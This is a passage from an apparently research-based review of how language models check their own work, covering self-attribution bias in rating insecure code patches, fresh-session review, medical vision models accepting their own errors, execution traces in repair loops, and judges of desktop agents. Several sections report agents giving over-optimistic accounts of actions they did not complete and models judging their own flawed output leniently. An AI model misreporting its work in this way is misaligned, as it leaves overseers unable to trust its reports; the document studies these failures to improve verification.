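|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues, insecure patches | 0 to 10 | Typically up to 0.5 | Up to 5% |
| Chae and colleagues, story selections | 1 to 7 | 0.43 | 7% |
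| Chae and colleagues, research proposals | 1 to 10 | 0.20 | 2% |

The effect that Khullar and colleagues treat as negligible is therefore about as large as the one that Chae and colleagues treat as a bias. Khullar's group compared its effect with the much larger effect of the model's own turn, while Chae's group compared its effect with zero. Khullar's half-point is also a spread between averages, so it does not show whether the models rated work higher when it was labelled as theirs. Both studies found that stating an author changes ratings slightly, but they differ in how much weight they give to that change, and perhaps in whether it always goes in the same direction.

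For the research proposals, the label "your own" raised the overall score and the scores for novelty and excitement, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12 points.

Neither label test shows whether an author's name affects the detection of errors. Story selections have no right answer, and all the patches in Khullar's label test were insecure. If a label lowered the scores of good and bad work equally, the AUROC would not change. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) included both sound and flawed work, but its labels concerned human authors. Two models reviewed scientific manuscripts under the names of prestigious authors, less prestigious ones or none. The labels changed neither the scores of sound manuscripts nor how often the models found the errors in flawed ones.

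### A label on the model's earlier answer

Khullar and colleagues varied the stated author only in the baseline, where the model was already reading the patch in a user's message. They did not test whether a label can cancel a model's tendency to stick to an answer it gave earlier in the same conversation. The closest evidence on that question is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025).

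Researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and let it answer again. The transcript either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. In a follow-up, the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, and the rates were nearly equal, at 33.2% and 31.3%.

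A control experiment showed that Gemma was not just copying the answer it saw. The model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases but its own answer in only 8.8%.

A model that changes its mind more often is not necessarily more accurate, so Kumaran and colleagues also calculated how confident Gemma should have been. Suppose that it is 80% sure of answer B, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time recommends A. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B becomes:

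(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, averaged over many questions.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agreed with the first answer | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagreed with the first answer | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Without advice, seeing its own answer made Gemma overconfident, and hiding the answer removed the overconfidence. But when an adviser disagreed and Gemma could not see its answer, it lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. Seeing the answer partly offset this overreaction. Separating a model from its answer may therefore help when the model checks its work alone, but hurt when someone else is criticising the work.

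### Reviewing work in a fresh session

The third remedy removes the whole conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested it with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of the model's own work in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. For example, one function meant to count business days included Saturdays.

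Claude reviewed each piece in four ways. A fresh session was given only the work, and another separate session, the subagent, was also given the instructions that had produced it. In the original session, Claude did a single review with the full history, and a second review after the first.

Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision, the share of reported problems that match planted errors, with recall, the share of planted errors that the review finds:

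F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a review reports four problems and only one of them is among the five planted errors, its precision is 25%, its recall is 20%, and its F1 is 22%.

| Review | Problems reported per piece | Planted errors found, out of 5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 4.5 | 1.4 | 28.6% |
| Same session, single review | 5.6 | 1.4 | 27.1% |
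| Subagent, work and instructions | 4.3 | 1.1 | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 5.5 | 1.1 | 21.7% |

The fresh session did reliably better than a second review in the same session. Its lead over a single same-session review was only 1.5 percentage points and could easily be chance (p = 0.26), and its lead over the subagent was not statistically significant either.

Song's first version made the stronger claim that the fresh session ranked first in all three runs of the experiment, but it had done so only in the first run. When re-examining the records, Song also found that 92% of the problem descriptions in one run of single reviews appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Nobody could confirm that the descriptions were the model's unedited output, so Song excluded the run. If Song had kept it, all three of the fresh session's leads would have passed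 the usual test of significance.

Even the lead over the second review is hard to interpret. Claude reviewed the work only once in the fresh session, so the natural comparison is with a single review in the original session, and that showed no reliable difference. Claude could also see its first review when it wrote the second, and it may have left out problems it had already listed, which would lower the second review's score. Claude reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh one. Song's scoring program compared keywords with a Korean list of errors, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found in English.

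Other features of the design could have hidden a real benefit. Claude produced both the pieces and the planted mistakes, but the mistakes were deliberate. A model may find it harder to notice mistakes it made unknowingly, so a test with natural errors might favour the fresh session more. Reports of genuine flaws that Song had not planted also counted as false alarms.

Song estimates that a session that produced a document often holds more than 50,000 tokens, while a review in a fresh session holds about 5,000. Models tend to use long inputs less reliably, so any benefit of a fresh session could come from the shorter input rather than from hiding the author.

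Song also used fresh sessions to check the paper itself. One found 15 errors in the draft. Another found that seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names, which the earlier review had missed. The paper's first version still attributed to Tsui two figures that do not appear in Tsui's paper, so even a fresh session can accept a plausible number it cannot check.

### Why reasoning does not remove the bias

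Reasoning models mostly corrected the errors that Tsui planted in their own turn. But when Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it rated its own insecure code, its bias did not consistently shrink. Differences between the two tests probably explain the different results.

In Tsui's test, a habit of writing "Wait" and recalculating is often enough, because the model can check whether a sum is right. In Khullar's test, the user asks for a numerical score for a finished patch. A model may reconsider the patch at length and still have to decide how serious a doubtful line of code is, and extra reasoning can produce reasons to excuse the line as well as to condemn it.

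The mistakes in Tsui's test were also off-policy, since the models had not made them. Self-attribution bias mostly fades in that situation, so a model could pass Tsui's test and still judge a patch it had just written too leniently. In some of Khullar's tests, the bias weakened as the reasoning became longer. Khullar and colleagues suggest this happened because the judge saw the patch without the reasoning that had produced it, which made the exchange less like true on-policy judging. Neither study ran both tests on the same reasoning model.

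### The examiner's question and the fresh session

Labelling a model's work as another author's resembles the examiner's question to stroke patients in that both change only the words about whose performance is at issue, but Khullar's models were already reading the patch as outsiders when they saw the label. The clinical equivalent would be to show a patient the video of the paralysed stooge and vary what the examiner says about who the man is.

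Marcel's comparison of patients' ratings of themselves and of the examiner is more like the comparison between a model's own turn and a fresh conversation. Mr Ward, the invented patient, marked the examiner down only for actions that need the left hand, and the fresh conversation similarly lowered the ratings of broken patches more than those of working ones. Judging from outside improved detection in both cases, whereas the labels in Chae's second experiment lowered the ratings of work that the judge had found equally good.

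A patient gives both answers within one interview, with the same memories and the same paralysed arm, whereas two sessions of a model share only its weights, the numbers learned in training. A correct rating in a fresh session shows that the model can recognise the fault, but not that this knowledge was available in the conversation where it approved the patch.

The better judgement also has to change the original one. Patients who had just answered for the physiotherapist showed little sign of changing their own view. Likewise, a fresh session's verdict has no effect on the original conversation until somebody pastes it in, and the model then receives it as another party's advice. Models take such advice more readily than these patients do. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma gave up its first answer in 39.2% of cases if that answer was still visible and in 85.0% if it was hidden. ED accepted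 her doctors' word that she had had a stroke but went on insisting that she could walk.

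## Errors that a model repeats when it checks its own answer

Checking an answer in a fresh session can hide who wrote it, which can help a model use what it already knows to find mistakes, but the model still won't have any knowledge it lacked before. If models accept their own mistakes even when nobody tells them who wrote the answer, attributing the answer to someone else is unlikely to fix those mistakes on its own.

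### Wrong answers about medical images

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. In a new session, each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer, labeled only "Proposed Answer", and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers call this audit VeriMap.

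On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers and about 81% of their right ones, so acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right. Answers about medical images seem unusually hard to check. In a separate comparison, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on ordinary ones.

A lenient checker will accept other models' mistakes as well as its own. To test whether the models treated their own mistakes differently, Jin and colleagues had all six judge 20,394 wrong answers that the six had written, without saying which model wrote each one. They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of acceptance are the number of answers accepted divided by the number rejected, as in this invented example.

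| Wrong answers written by | Accepted | Rejected | Odds of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| Other models | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |

The odds ratio here is 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6, although the checker accepted its own wrong answers only one and a half times as often as the others.

After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, all six models in the real data were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even with authorship hidden. The odds ratios for this own-error dependence ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu to 8.53 for Google's MedGemma.

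Missing knowledge may explain much of why a model rejects other models' wrong answers more often than its own. Its own wrong answers are all to questions it got wrong, but some of the other models' wrong answers are to questions it can answer, so it can reject those. The statistical analysis allowed for some questions being harder for particular checkers, which should remove part of this difference but perhaps not all.

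Self-preference explains some of the rest. When the six models judged an equal number of right and wrong answers, they favoured their own in both groups, but by 7 points more on average when the answers were wrong. This gap varied widely between models. Gemma 4 favoured its own wrong answers by 36 points and its own right answers by 10, while MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio, favoured its wrong answers by 13 points and its right answers by 14.

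### Solving the problem again

A checker might accept a wrong answer because seeing it makes other answers harder to think of. To test this, Jin and colleagues hid the answer and had each model solve the question again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a stricter recount of 1,503 wrong answers, only 125 of the new answers (8.3%) were right.

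Directing the models to the relevant part of the image did not reliably help either. On a subset of questions, marking that part lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of right answers by 6.4 points, so the models rejected more answers of both kinds without clearly becoming better at detecting errors.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when a model gives an equivalent wrong answer in its main reply and in 15 further attempts. Repeating the question cannot expose such an error. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues similarly that repeated checks stop helping when the checker accepts certain errors every time. The invented example below follows 100 wrong answers through a series of checks, all of which an answer must pass to be accepted.

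| Number of checks | Still accepted if every answer has an 80% chance at each check | Still accepted if 60 always pass and 40 pass half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 51 | 65 |
| 10 | 11 | 60 |

A single check gives the same result in both columns, so a developer who measures only the average error rate cannot tell whether more checks will help.

Wrong verdicts can also do harm when a model uses them as feedback. In another experiment, a fresh session judged each answer, and the model answered again after seeing the verdict and explanation, for up to five rounds. Of the initially wrong answers, 67% to 96% ended up wrong and approved, depending on the dataset, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

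### Testing one visible difference

Jin and colleagues then replaced the general question "Is this correct?" with a narrower one. Suppose that a model says the liver is the enlarged organ on a scan and then approves its own answer. The repair uses the same model in separate sessions:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing "liver", and this time says "spleen".
2. A session that sees both answers, but not the scan, writes a question that separates them, such as whether the enlarged organ is on the patient's left or right.
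3. A session that sees the scan and this question, but neither answer, records what the scan shows.
4. A session that sees this record and both answers in random order picks the answer that fits.

If the last session picks "spleen", the procedure withdraws the approval of "liver".

In a trial of this idea, the test withdrew approval from 2,809 wrong answers (23.9% of the wrong answers approved) and 1,064 right ones (12.1% of the right answers approved), so nearly three in four withdrawals were justified. But the trial could test an answer only when the second attempt had produced a different one, so it missed every error that the model repeated.

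The table shows the results of the full procedure, MirageCheck, on one of the five datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 72% | 15% | 56% |
| Withdraw approvals at random | 66% | 23% | 55% |
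| Withdraw approval if a second attempt differs | 65% | 19% | 58% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 31% | 64% |

MirageCheck approved far fewer wrong answers but rejected twice as many right ones. The researchers describe the random control as matched to MirageCheck, but by these figures it withdrew far fewer approvals. A matched control would have done no better, because withdrawing approvals at random only moves balanced accuracy towards 50%.

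The procedure needed about nine calls to the model per question. On the dataset of expert-level questions, its balanced accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary check, perhaps because the models knew too little to make a useful observation. Over five rounds of self-correction, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at 41.3%, almost where it had started. It prevented the loss that the ordinary check had caused but did little to correct the original mistakes.

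### How plausible the wrong answer looks

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge its answers. The model confirmed 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. For 1,929 of the questions, the researchers also had GPT-4o write three kinds of wrong answer. The prompt called each answer "the candidate's" instead of "your answer".

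| Wrong answer | Share that Gemma accepted |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% |
| Plausible alternative | 31% |
| On the right topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| Unrelated to the question | 2% |

The three kinds of planted answer concerned the same questions, so the fall from 31% to 2% probably reflects how plausible the answers looked. The gap between 59% and 31% is harder to interpret because the questions differed. Gemma had got every question in the set of its own errors wrong, but it probably knew the answers to most of the questions with planted errors. Still, Gemma accepted most of its own mistakes when the prompt did not call them its own.

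Kumaran and colleagues also looked for signals that separated the mistakes Gemma would accept from those it would reject. The probability Gemma gave to the words of its answer barely separated them, with an AUROC of 0.53. This counts against familiar wording as the main reason for missed errors, at least in answers a few tokens long. Gemma's stated confidence did better, at 0.70. A simple classifier trained on Gemma's activation at the line break right after the answer reached 0.96.

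Gemma computes that activation before it processes the request to check the answer, so the request cannot change it. A label placed before the answer could change it, but the researchers did not test this.

Gemma often failed to correct mistakes it had detected. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted, but only about a third of the changed answers were right. It corrected roughly 15% of its original mistakes. The classifier was only modestly better than chance, at 0.61, at predicting which changes would succeed.

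### Using another model as the checker

A different model might have knowledge that the first one lacks. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested 48 pairs of open models on mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning. One model answered, and the other read the full answer, with a warning that it might be wrong, and then wrote the final answer. Each model in a pair took both roles, giving 96 arrangements.

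In mathematics, review by Qwen3-8B raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 33.2 points. But Qwen answering alone was 6.4 points more accurate than Llama with Qwen's review, so most of the apparent benefit of review came from using a better model. Only nine of the 96 arrangements beat the stronger model working alone.

Reviewers tended to follow the answer they were reviewing. For example, Qwen correctly counted 11 primes up to 31 when working alone. Llama's answer listed the primes only up to 29, and when Qwen reviewed it, Qwen stated the right limit but copied the shorter list and answered 10. When only the reviewer could answer a question correctly on its own, the final answer was right 40% of the time if the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% if it was the weaker one.

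The extra step of reviewing probably did not cause the loss of right answers. In a control test in mathematics, reviewers who saw their own right answers kept 467 of 468. When they saw another model's wrong answers to the same questions, they kept only 306 of their own right answers. These models were therefore no more critical of an answer when it came from another model. Telling reviewers to commit to an answer before reading the other model's did not help either, perhaps because the other answer was already in the input.

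Having both models answer independently and then choosing between their answers worked better. A small classifier that used features such as answer length and token probabilities beat the stronger model by 1.2 points on average. However, the classifier had to be trained on questions with known answers, and Zhang and Shrestha did not test closed frontier models.

A second model is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong, especially if both are accurate overall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

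### Which errors reattribution can reach

Reattribution can help when a model has the knowledge to reject an error but fails to use it. This seems true of only a minority of natural mistakes on questions with short answers. Tsui's models corrected about a tenth or fewer of their mistakes when these were placed in the user's turn, the medical models corrected 8.3% by solving the question again, and Gemma corrected roughly 15%. Any second attempt would probably have produced some of these corrections.

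The share of its own errors that a model can recognise may be much larger for code. If the near-perfect baseline in Khullar's experiment is correct, a model reading its patches in a new conversation could recognise almost all the broken ones. A developer can test whether the model knows enough to correct an error by having it solve the problem several times without seeing its first answer. If some attempts are right, a new frame may help, but if every attempt repeats the same mistake, the model needs outside evidence, such as the result of running the code.

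Training can also extend what a model can detect. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded small Qwen models for correctly judging whether their own mathematical solutions were right. This raised the smallest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions from 45.6% to 62.3%, whereas training it to solve problems raised that accuracy only to 46.0%. The two kinds of training worked about equally well for the largest of the three models. Unlike a change of frame, training a model to judge its solutions gives it new information, because the rewards depend on the correct answers.

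The closest clinical parallel to a model that repeats its error is the seven of Moro's 11 patients who failed to recognise paralysis in another patient as well as in themselves. A clinician can check for this in advance by showing the patient someone else who appears paralysed. A developer would have to check each answer separately, because the same model may have the knowledge needed for one question but not the next.

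## Execution results as a model's view of its own failure

Outside evidence of an error is easy to get when a model has written a program, because a computer can run it. Developers usually set up a loop in which the model writes a program, other software runs it on one or more tests, and the result comes back into the conversation as text. The model then writes new versions until one passes or the attempts run out. Agents that operate a desktop work in a similar loop, but the result of each action is usually a screenshot.

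### A bug that rereading can miss

The Python function below should return the position at which a number, x, belongs in a sorted list.

```
def position(x, numbers):
    def look(i):
        if i == len(numbers) or x <= numbers[i]:
            return i
        return look(i + 1)
```

The inner function, `look`, moves along the list until it finds a number at least as large as x or reaches the end. These lines are correct, and someone rereading the code will probably check them because they contain all the logic. But the outer function is missing a last line such as `return look(0)`, so `look` never runs and Python returns None, its value for "nothing".

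Suppose a test asks where 42 belongs among -5, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. The right answer is 6, because counting starts at 0.

| Feedback | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The test failed. |
| Error message | Expected 6 but got None. |
| Execution trace | x is 42. Python defines `look`. The function returns None. |

The error message fits several faults. For example, the function would also return `None` if `return` were missing before `look(i + 1)`. The trace rules that out because it contains no step inside `look`. *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (Haque, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the value of traces with a longer bug of this kind.

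### How much the feedback can reveal

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, measure feedback in bits. If a fault is equally likely to be in any of 32 lines, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A verdict has only two possible values, so it contains at most one bit. Let L be the faulty line, b the verdict, y the value the program returned, and τ the trace. I(L; b) is the number of bits that b reveals about L, and:

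I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

This order holds because, for a given test, the trace determines the returned value, which determines the verdict. Each step can lose information about the fault but cannot add any. The formula gives an upper limit on what a model could learn from each kind of feedback, but a model may learn much less.

When a program crashes, the error message usually includes a line number close to the fault. When it runs but returns a wrong answer, the message shows only which test failed. Wrong answers therefore tend to remain after repeated repair attempts. After up to five repairs by four of the Qwen2.5 models, wrong answers made up 79% of the remaining failures on one set of programming tasks and all 40 on another.

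An execution trace lets a model look up the values its program produced instead of working them out step by step. If the model gets each step right 98% of the time, it will work through 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

### Reviewing an answer without outside evidence

Several early studies reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that two of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. They repeated the procedure with and without that help. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy.

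| Procedure | School mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| Up to two reviews, stopping once the answer is right | 84.3% | 89.7% |
| Two reviews, with the model deciding whether to change its answer | 74.7% | 41.8% |

When revision stops at the right answer, only wrong answers get another try, so accuracy cannot fall. The common-sense questions were multiple-choice, and a model that picks a different option after each failure will improve even if it learns nothing from the review. When revision did not stop at the right answer, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. GPT-4 also did worse after reviewing its answers, falling from 95.5% to 89.0% in mathematics. Both models are from 2023, and reasoning models may do better, since Tsui found that they corrected most errors planted in their own turn.

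Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no convincing case of a model correcting its answers on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to write itself. Correction worked when reliable outside feedback was available, and after training on large amounts of correction data. They also warned against unfair comparisons. If a model can search the web only when revising, the improvement may just show that it should have searched before its first answer.

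### The same loop with and without a real run

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, tested whether running the code helps models debug their own programs. In one task, models translated functions from C++ to Python, with ten tests for each function. In another, they wrote short Python programs and could see one of three tests. The researchers also ran the experiment without executing any tests, so the models had to judge their programs by reading them. The table shows how often GPT-4's programs were correct.

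| Feedback | Translation, tests run | Translation, tests not run | Python, tests run | Python, tests not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 77.3% | 77.3% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Right or wrong | 80.9% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 76.0% |
| Results of the tests | 88.8% | – | 80.6% | – |
| Model's explanation of its code | 90.4% | 78.0% | 80.4% | 76.0% |
| Model's imagined trace | 89.5% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 76.4% |

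When the tests ran, the explanation and the imagined trace added little to the test results. The "trace" in this study is the model's own account of what its program would do, so it cannot reveal anything the model failed to foresee.

The translation loop revised only programs that had failed the tests, so it left correct programs alone, as the stopping rule did in Huang's experiment. This is reasonable when the tests already exist, as they often do in software development, but it makes the gain of up to 13 points a poor measure of how well the model understood its mistakes. On the Python task, where two tests stayed hidden, accuracy rose by up to 7.8 points when the code was run and 3.6 points when it was not.

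*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao et al., 2023) extended the comparison beyond programming tasks. Its models checked factual answers with a Google search, mathematical programs with a Python interpreter, and possibly offensive text with a toxicity-scoring service. The researchers then tested ChatGPT without the tool, keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

| Task | First output | Loop without the tool | Loop with the tool |
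|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions (F1) | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| School mathematics (accuracy) | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Prompts that led to toxic text | 19.2% | 22.3% | 4.0% |

Search helped with the factual questions, probably because it supplied facts. It helped more at the review stage than at the start, since a version of the model that searched while writing its first answer scored only 64.8. The interpreter added only 1.2 points in mathematics. The result for toxic text is less impressive than it looks because the same service gave the feedback and scored the final text.

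### Repairing a program or starting again

A repair loop uses extra model calls that could instead go toward writing new programs. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared these two uses of the same budget. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each one once, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as when it wrote 20 programs. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs on each, it solved only 0.97 times as many as when it wrote 22. GPT-4 therefore benefited more from varied first attempts than from repeated repairs of the same program.

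GPT-4's weak point seemed to be explaining what had gone wrong. When human programmers replaced its explanations with their own, the share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4 had received the failed test both times, so it often drew the wrong conclusion from evidence it already had.

A recorded trace could make the evidence easier to interpret, but the results are mixed. Haque and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 faulty programs with an error message, with or without a trace. The trace improved repairs in only two of six combinations of model and dataset. With GPT-4, it raised the share of correct fixes from 52.9% to 55.8% on programs submitted to coding problems and from 49.3% to 51.1% on planted bugs, but lowered it from 79.1% to 73.7% on students' programs. Imagined traces gave the lowest share of correct fixes in five of the six combinations.

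On two of the three datasets, failed repairs tended to have longer traces. A long trace may distract the model, but harder problems may also produce longer traces. Shortening the trace with another model helped more consistently, which gives some support to the distraction explanation. The model had not written any of these bugs itself, so the experiment does not show whether a trace helps a model recognise its own mistakes.

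Adnan and Kuhn did use the models' own mistakes. They took the failures that remained after five repairs with ordinary error messages, all of them wrong answers, and compared two ways of continuing. In one, the model wrote six new programs without feedback. In the other, it started a new repair loop of up to six programs, and the feedback included the failed program with the recorded values beside each line.

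| Tasks | Remaining failures | Solved by new programs | Solved with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, practical programming | 1,014 | 227 | 299 |
| HumanEval, short functions | 40 | 20 | 21 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | 449 | 29 | 22 |

The trace helped on BigCodeBench, most of all for the largest model, which solved 58 tasks with it and 34 without feedback. A strong model may keep writing much the same wrong program unless it gets new information. With a trace, the models also resubmitted identical code in 8% of their attempts instead of 28%. The paper's abstract gives the repair rate with a trace as 26.7%, but 299 out of 1,014 is 29.5%.

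The researchers did not run a control in which a new repair loop used ordinary error messages on the same failures. Some of the 299 successes could come from restarting the loop, so the comparison with new programs does not isolate what the trace added to the error message.

On the contest problems, the trace gave no advantage even when the model could see the test that failed. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that contest programs often fail because the model has misunderstood the problem or chosen the wrong method. In that case, the trace accurately records a program carrying out the wrong plan. They did not sort the failures by cause, so this is a plausible guess. Adding more traces did not help either. On BigCodeBench, a trace of one failed test led to 299 repairs, while traces of all the failed tests led to 261.

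### Tests that share the author's mistake

All these loops depend on tests, which somebody has to write in ordinary use. If the model writes them, it may repeat the error it made in the program. For example, a model asked for a program that counts the days from Monday to Friday, including both, might write one that subtracts 1 from 5 and returns 4. If its test also expects 4, the program passes and the loop stops.

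A wrong test can also do harm when the program is correct. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025), four models wrote programs and ten tests for each problem. After two rounds of revision, their accuracy on an extended version of HumanEval depended heavily on the source of the feedback.

| Model | First program | Supplied tests | Model's own tests | Trace only, no verdict |
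|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

Every model improved with supplied tests but got worse with tests it wrote itself. GPT-4o got about 90% of the expected results right, but only 59% of its test sets were free of errors, so correct programs often failed. On these easier problems, most programs that failed the models' own tests were correct, and the model would break a working program unless it identified the test as wrong.

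If GPT-4o's errors had been scattered at random, only about a third of its sets of ten tests would have been entirely correct. In fact 59% were, so the errors clustered in certain problems. Misreading the task would produce this pattern, and the same misreading could also affect the program.

Feedback from a model's own tests did less harm when it gave only a verdict. Claude lost 2.4 points when told only that its program was wrong, and 9.7 points when the feedback included the expected result, which can be incorrect and give the model a wrong target. On contest problems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 46.0% to 49.1% with verdicts from its own tests. Most of its first programs for these problems were wrong, so a failed test was more likely to indicate a real error.

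The last column of the table shows an attempt to avoid wrong targets. The model received the test's input and a recorded trace of its program, but not the expected result or a verdict, so it had to decide whether the values made sense. This prevented most of the damage but raised accuracy by less than a point for any model, so recorded facts alone did not reveal many errors. The model also needed a reliable idea of what the values should have been.

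### When a passing result is not success

Supplied tests can also mislead if they cover too little. In 27.8% of the contest failures that Adnan and Kuhn collected, the program had passed every test the model could see and failed only hidden ones, so the results available to the model indicated success. *TraceCoder* (2026) describes how a loop that relies only on pass or fail results can cycle without making progress, and it adds recorded traces and a memory of earlier failed repairs.

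Agents that operate a desktop often have no tests, because somebody has to write a script for each task that checks, say, whether a file contains the right numbers. Without a script, the developer may ask a model to judge the record of the run. In *Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025), a model judged from screenshots whether agents had completed tasks in 42 Mac applications. Its verdicts matched human labels up to 73% of the time. Agents that received its feedback succeeded 27% more often, which would raise a 40% success rate to about 51%.

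An agent's own account of a run is a poor substitute for the record of what happened. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) reports that agents often describe their actions too optimistically. An agent may report clicking a button when the screenshot shows that it missed, or filling in one spreadsheet cell when it changed another. A judge that relies on this account will repeat the mistake. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reproduces a judge prompt that includes the agent's reasoning along with its actions and the first and last screenshots.

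The case studies in *OSReward* (2026) include a run in which the agent's narration outweighed the evidence, even though the command the task required never appeared in the terminal. In another run, the agent saved a spreadsheet with a plausible-looking formula that returned zero, although the source data on the screen were not zero. Several judges accepted a third run that human reviewers had marked as a failure.

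Some failures can't be seen in a recording. If an agent types the correct formula but closes the window before saving, each screenshot looks right but the file on the disk is unchanged. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* therefore uses two judges, one that checks each step against the screen and another that inspects files and databases on the machine. In long runs, it is also hard to find the moment that matters. *AgentHorizon* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing judges that receive a whole run at once with judges that can search through it.

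### Execution traces compared with video replay

Execution traces, like video replay, usually show a failure after it is over. LM watched her film afterwards, and a model receives a trace once it has finished writing the program. An agent that runs each step as it goes is more like D'Imperio's patients, who judged their abilities more accurately during the failed attempt.

An execution trace changes the model's viewpoint less than the film changed LM's. The film showed LM her body from outside, as the examiner saw it. A trace shows the model what its program did, but the program can stay in the model's own turn, and the model may still treat it as its own work. Even if a trace helps, that does not show that the model judges better as an outsider.

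LM's film and an execution trace differ mainly in the evidence they add. LM could already see her motionless arm, so the film mostly showed her facts that had been available to her. A model that writes a program without running it can only predict what the program will do, so the trace gives it new information. Its improvement after seeing the trace is like a patient learning from an X-ray that a bone is broken, and is not evidence of earlier denial.

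Agents that operate a desktop are a closer match to LM's case. If the agent received a screenshot after its click, then by the time it reported success it could have seen that the click had missed. A recording of the run would add little evidence, like LM's film, so if the agent changed its mind after watching it, that would show the record's presentation mattered. But a different model or a separate session often judges the run, which is as if the examiner had watched the film and told LM what it showed.

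Patients and models can also both understand a record without applying it, as FG did with the film of his leg. Between a quarter and a third of the replies that Adnan and Kuhn collected after a single trace mentioned the trace, but most of the programs still failed. Patients and models probably fail to apply the record for different reasons, since a model may accept the trace completely and still not know how to write a correct program.

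One experiment could separate the effect of evidence from that of authorship by showing a model its own faulty program in either its own turn or the user's turn, with or without an execution trace. If the trace helped equally in both positions, the model would have lacked only the facts. If the trace helped more when the program was in the user's turn, the model would resemble FG, who judged another man's paralysis from a film more accurately than his own.

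## Whether self-knowledge is a form of self-interpretation

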